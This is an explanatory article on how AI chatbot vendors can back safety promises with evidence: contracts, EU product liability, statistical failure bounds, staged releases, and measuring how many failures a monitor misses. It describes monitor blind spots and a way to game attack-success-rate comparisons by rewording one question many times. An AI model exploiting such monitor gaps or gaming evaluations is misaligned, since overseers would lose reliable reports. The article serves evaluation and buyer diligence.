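Other insurers see these exclusions as an opportunity. The Armilla Insured policy explicitly covers legal costs, settlements and other claims that arise from AI errors. AXA XL has added a generative AI extension to its cyber insurance which, according to Weldon, can cover liability for breaches of regulations such as the EU AI Act. A buyer who relies on a vendor's insurance should therefore check for an exclusion and a limit, and find out whether other customers' claims count towards the same limit. If 500 customers claim for losses from the same faulty update, a shared limit of €5 million provides an average of at most €10,000 each.

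### What the contract takes back

A vendor's contract often promises much less than its advertising. Standard software terms commonly provide the product "as is", disclaim any promise that it is accurate, and limit what the customer can recover. For example, OpenAI's terms for individual users in the United States have limited its total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Under those terms, somebody who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240, even if the chatbot's advice caused a larger loss. Business contracts are usually more generous, but they often also cap liability at a year's fees.

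A vendor can include these clauses in good faith, since one that charges a few cents for an answer cannot insure every decision that customers base on it. But if a salesperson promises "zero incidents" and the buyer then signs a contract with an "as is" clause, the clause probably applies instead of the promise. Many business contracts also include a term under which the written agreement replaces anything the parties said before, so a buyer who wants to rely on the sales promise has to get it into the contract.

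European law limits the effect of these clauses when a product injures somebody. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. No contract term can exclude or reduce this liability.

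The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. Only individuals can claim compensation. Someone injured by an AI product's dangerous medical advice may have a claim, but the job candidate who missed a better-paid job does not, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. It also excludes discrimination by itself. Victims of those harms must rely on other laws, and a business customer still depends mainly on its contract.

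A certificate gives the vendor limited help in such a case. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. A product that complied is not presumed free of defects, although the court can take its compliance into account. The court can also presume that an AI system was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the system's technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce, so an assessment of the original version offers little defence against claims about them.

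Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented it. A vendor that advertises "zero incidents" encourages people to expect no errors, which may make the product easier to prove defective than if the vendor had disclosed a failure rate and explained what users should check. The directive is too new for any court to have ruled on such an advertisement, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against publishing one.

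## How can a promise be worded so that the evidence supports it?

Instead of promising "zero incidents", a vendor can tell customers what it tested, what it found and where the result applies. In a supported claim, the vendor defines the failure, describes the operating conditions (the users, tasks, inputs and tools covered) and identifies the version of the system. It gives the number of tests, explains how the testers chose them, and states the upper bound on the failure rate with its confidence level. It also lists the known gaps and states what would cause the claim to expire.

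Suppose the vendor of the customer-service chatbot, which got through 3,000 test conversations without a failure, wants to advertise "zero incidents guaranteed". If it ran the test well, it could honestly write this instead:

> In September 2026 we tested version 4.2 of the chatbot in 3,000 conversations. Each began with a different question, drawn at random from those that customers had sent our human agents in English this year. Two people read every answer. They found none that gave a false price, offered a refund our policy does not allow, or revealed another customer's details. If future questions are similar, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below 1 in 1,000 conversations. With a million conversations a month, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures a month. We did not test other languages or deliberate attacks. This statement expires on 31 March 2027,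 or earlier if we change the model, its instructions or its tools.

The statement leaves out the word "incident" because no customer acted on the test answers, so the vendor could count only failures. The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the rule of three and depends on the test sample being drawn at random. Deleting any part of the statement would make the claim broader than the evidence supports. Without the list of gaps, for example, a shop in Miami might assume the claim covers Spanish.

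A shop adds products and changes prices every day, so a claim that expired with each change would be useless. The vendor can exempt routine database updates from the expiry condition if it made such updates during the test and checked the answers afterwards.

Advertising can also accidentally widen the operating conditions. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document without official status, defines a system's "intended purpose" partly by the supplier's sales materials. Under these clauses, the supplier has to test the system for that purpose. A supplier that advertises a chatbot for "any customer, any question" may therefore have agreed to much more testing than it planned.

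### A ladder of claims

Kaur proposes a "claims ladder", which shows how many independent tests a developer must run without a failure before it can make each of five claims. The number depends on the failure rate that worries the customer.

| Claim after a clean test | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a stated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
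| The odds that the system fails this often, rather than half as often, are half what they were | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system that fails this often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds are a tenth of what they were | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds are a hundredth of what they were | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

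With 3,000 independent tests, the chatbot's vendor can make all five claims about a failure rate of 1%. It can also claim that a chatbot failing once in 1,000 conversations would probably not have passed, which requires 2,995 tests. If the 3,000 conversations were rewordings of 120 scenarios, and therefore counted as only about 880 independent tests, the vendor could give only an upper bound looser than 0.1%.

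The ladder is easy to use because a developer can look up how many tests it needs before it starts testing. But anybody can make the first claim, and ten clean tests support only a weak upper bound of 26%. The claims about odds help a regulator weigh an unsafe release against a delay, but they would confuse most customers. A plain upper bound is enough for a brochure or a contract.

Kaur also offers a reporting template with 22 fields to fill in for each category of harm. The fields include the number of tests and failures, the unit of counting, the bound, how much the results cluster, and how often the same test exposes a model known to be unsafe.

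Developers already hold the data for perhaps half of the template's fields, though Kaur considers it practical on the grounds that they hold all of it. The template requires an estimate of how failures cluster, which a test with no failures can't provide. It also requires the rate at which a test would flag an acceptably safe model, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate. Developers must also report the distance between the test and each part of production traffic, including attacks, for which no large public collection exists. A vendor should add two fields that the template lacks, one for failures that the judge missed and one for an expiry date.

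Developers rarely report even the easy fields. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Buyers could reasonably start by insisting on those two numbers. Kaur also recommends that developers publish their harm categories, sampling method and decision criteria before they test. A small vendor can do this by e-mailing its plan to the customer.

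### Adding a staged release

A vendor can learn much more once real customers use the system. In a staged release, the vendor first offers the system to a small share of customers and expands access only if the results stay good.

Suppose a randomly chosen tenth of the shop's customers use the chatbot for a month, while the others still reach human agents. This produces 100,000 conversations, and an automated monitor checks them all and detects no failure. If the monitor caught every failure, the upper bound would be 3/100,000, or 30 per million. But suppose it catches 80%. A failure that happens with probability p then shows up with probability 0.8p, so the clean month puts a limit on 0.8p, and

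p ≤ 3 / (0.8 × 100,000) ≈ 37 per million

If the monitor catches only 40% of failures, the bound doubles to 75 per million. At a million conversations a month, the chatbot would fail at most 37 or 75 times a month, depending on the monitor's catch rate, compared with up to 1,000 times under the bound from the pre-release test.

A staged release also limits the damage if the chatbot is bad. At one failure in 1,000 conversations, about three customers a day would get a bad answer during the first month, and a monitor that catches 80% of failures would almost certainly flag one within two days. If the monitor flags exactly one failure in the whole month, a promise of zero would already be false, but the vendor would only have to raise its published bound from 37 to about 59 per million, as long as it fixed the length of the stage in advance.

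This method exposes real customers to the risk, so it is unsuitable for harms that nobody would accept even once. It can also miss attackers, who may wait until the product is widely available. If the vendor changes the model halfway through, the count normally starts again.

### How much does the monitor miss?

To measure the monitor's detection rate, the vendor can have someone outside the monitoring team add 100 conversations with known failures to the stream the monitor reads, without showing them to customers. If the monitor flags 80, its detection rate is about 80%, but with a sample of 100 the true rate could be as low as 71%. Allowing for this while keeping 95% confidence overall raises the bound from 37 to 52 per million, and the vendor should publish the higher figure.

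Planted failures are useful only if they resemble real ones. Suppose the monitor catches all 80 planted cases that contain false prices but misses all 20 that contain another customer's details. Its average detection rate is 80%. But if all the chatbot's real failures are leaks of personal details, the monitor catches none of them, and 100,000 conversations without an alert put no upper limit on the failure rate. The vendor should therefore report a detection rate for each kind of failure.

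Independent review provides more realistic cases. Reviewers who cannot see the monitor's flags might read conversations from an earlier version until they find fifty failures. If the monitor flagged only twenty of these, its detection rate is about 40%. Reading a sample from the clean month would reveal much less, because at 37 failures per million conversations, a sample of 3,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including a failure.

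*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives a reason to keep people involved. It describes an AI agent system whose 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the incidents studied. The most productive way to detect failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would, and the team made this a weekly half-hour exercise. The comparison with the tests is partly circular, because the researchers had collected failures that the tests missed. The team also had an LLM criticise each day's outputs. This check found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs of its own, one of which made it wrongly report that a text had been cut short.

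A monitor that raises no alerts is weak evidence that nothing went wrong unless its detection rate has been measured. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that its developers checked with planted faults and then ran in production for twelve days without an alert. Nobody found a relevant failure by other means during that time. Because there were no alerts to count, the researchers followed their preregistered rules and reported no figure for the share of correct alerts. They claimed only that the monitor had not caused a flood of false alarms and had required no additional LLM calls.

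### Promises about outcomes and promises about conduct

*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that people often take a developer's promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, when the developer has promised only to measure how safe it is.

A vendor can promise how it will act, because that depends mostly on its own staff, but it can only estimate outcomes that depend on the model, its users and any attackers. For example, a vendor that supplies a chatbot to a shop cannot know that the chatbot will never reveal a customer's address. It can promise to tell the shop within 24 hours of discovering such a leak, and the shop can check whether it kept that promise.

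Public buyers have begun to write promises about conduct into contracts. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a new clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026 at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government. The table combines that article with FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The right-hand column comes from the European Commission's model clauses and, for compensation, from *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

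| Subject | GSA clause | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A record that summarises the system's intermediate steps | Automatic logs for the system's lifetime; live access for the buyer is optional |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before a material change, such as a new model; within 7 days if a change weakens safeguards or performance | Updated documents at least with every substantial modification |
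| Notice of incidents | Within 72 hours for data-security incidents, with daily updates, and for material violations of the clause | Procedures for reporting serious incidents |
| Withdrawal | The government can suspend use at any time | A "stop" button or similar; immediate corrective action by the supplier |
| Retesting | The government can run its own automated assessments | A new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
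| Compensation | Liability for decommissioning costs, after termination for cause, up to 25% of the order | Terms on what to indemnify |

These terms leave gaps that a buyer may want to fill. The GSA's 72-hour deadlines cover data security and violations of the clause, so they would not clearly apply if a chatbot gave a thousand veterans wrong advice about their benefits without leaking any data. The 25% cap applies to the cost of removing a system and does not compensate anyone the system harmed. A buyer who wants to be paid when a system performs poorly needs something like the warranties described earlier.

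The EU clauses require a new assessment only after changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or the system's purpose. The supplier carries out the assessment itself. A supplier that planned monthly retraining from the start might never have to repeat the assessment, so a buyer could ask for the 3,000-conversation test on every new version. After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI made a broadly similar promise to let behaviour problems block a launch.

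Neither document sets a deadline in hours for a vendor to withdraw a bad version. A vendor can offer one if it practises switching back to the previous version every quarter, because it will then know what deadline it can safely promise. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o.

Promises about conduct can also be too vague to check. The GSA's final clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A buyer would struggle to prove that a contractor had broken that promise. "We monitor the system continuously" has the same weakness. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a composite example, drawn from several companies' experience, in which a model's answers gradually grew longer and slowed the service for users. The team had no alert for length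 and noticed only three weeks later, while going through old support tickets. A useful promise lists the kinds of failure that will trigger an alert and states how many conversations people will read each week.

A vendor can promise to run a check daily, but it should not promise to find every failure within a day. The monitor in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* runs every morning at 06:30, so if it can detect a failure, it would do so within 24 hours. The paper calls this a property of the schedule rather than evidence that the monitor detects failures.

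### Questions for the vendor

A buyer can usually expose an unsupported guarantee by asking a few questions:

- What counts as a failure, and who judged the answers? If the vendor can't answer, its count of zero has no clear meaning.
- How many independent cases did you test, and how did you choose them? The rule of three then gives the best bound the vendor can claim.
- How many times did you run the test before the system passed? A clean result on the fourteenth attempt may be luck.
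- Has this test ever failed a system that you knew was bad? If not, the prompts may never have reached the model, as happened with Tkxel's catering assistant.
- Which version did you test, and what have you changed since?
- What did you leave out? A vendor that cannot name a single gap has probably not looked for one.
- What share of failures does your monitoring catch, and how did you measure it?
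- Will you put the guarantee in the contract, and what will you owe us if it turns out to be false?

The last question is easy to ask, and its answer may be the most informative. If the salesperson wants to keep both the guarantee and an "as is" clause, the buyer can ignore the guarantee.

A dishonest vendor can invent good answers, so the buyer should also run a small test. Trying the chatbot on 300 of the shop's own past questions takes a few days. If it fails even once, "never" is false. If it doesn't fail, the buyer has an independent upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for questions of that kind. The EU clauses let a public buyer require tests in its own environment.

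### Will the bolder vendor win the sale?

A vendor that promises "fewer than 1 in 1,000" will sometimes lose a sale to a competitor that promises "never". Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many sales vendors lose through honest wording.

A cautious vendor can also advertise firm promises, such as "We will tell you within 24 hours" or, if the payment service enforces the limit, "the chatbot cannot refund more than €50." The bounded failure rate can appear further down the brochure, where the customer's technical staff will look for it.

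The vendor can also suggest that the customer ask every bidder the questions above. If the tender form has a box for the upper bound, a vendor making a bolder promise must either fill it in or leave it visibly blank. Large buyers can most easily require this. The EU clauses, like the AI Act, already require suppliers to set probabilistic thresholds before they test. NTIA has suggested that rigorous, independent voluntary certification could encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness.

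The numbers in those boxes may not be comparable, however. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that somebody judged successful, and people use it to rank systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, concludes, in Kaur's summary, that the conditions for valid rankings are rarely met. A vendor could reword one easy question 300,000 times and enter "1 in 100,000" on the form. The buyer can compare bidders more fairly by giving them all the same unseen cases and having the same people judge the answers.

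A bounded claim also lasts longer than a promise of zero. A chatbot that fails only once in a million conversations still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first month at this shop. One failure would break a promise of zero but not a promise of "fewer than 52 per million." This should matter to a vendor that depends on renewals, but less to one that collects most of its money at signing.

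A small vendor may have too few customers to generate 100,000 monitored conversations. NTIA recorded a similar worry that compulsory certification would favour established companies. A small vendor can offer a looser bound, stricter conduct promises and a cheap trial, but it will still lose some customers to a competitor that promises zero incidents, at least until that competitor faces the consequences of breaking that promise.
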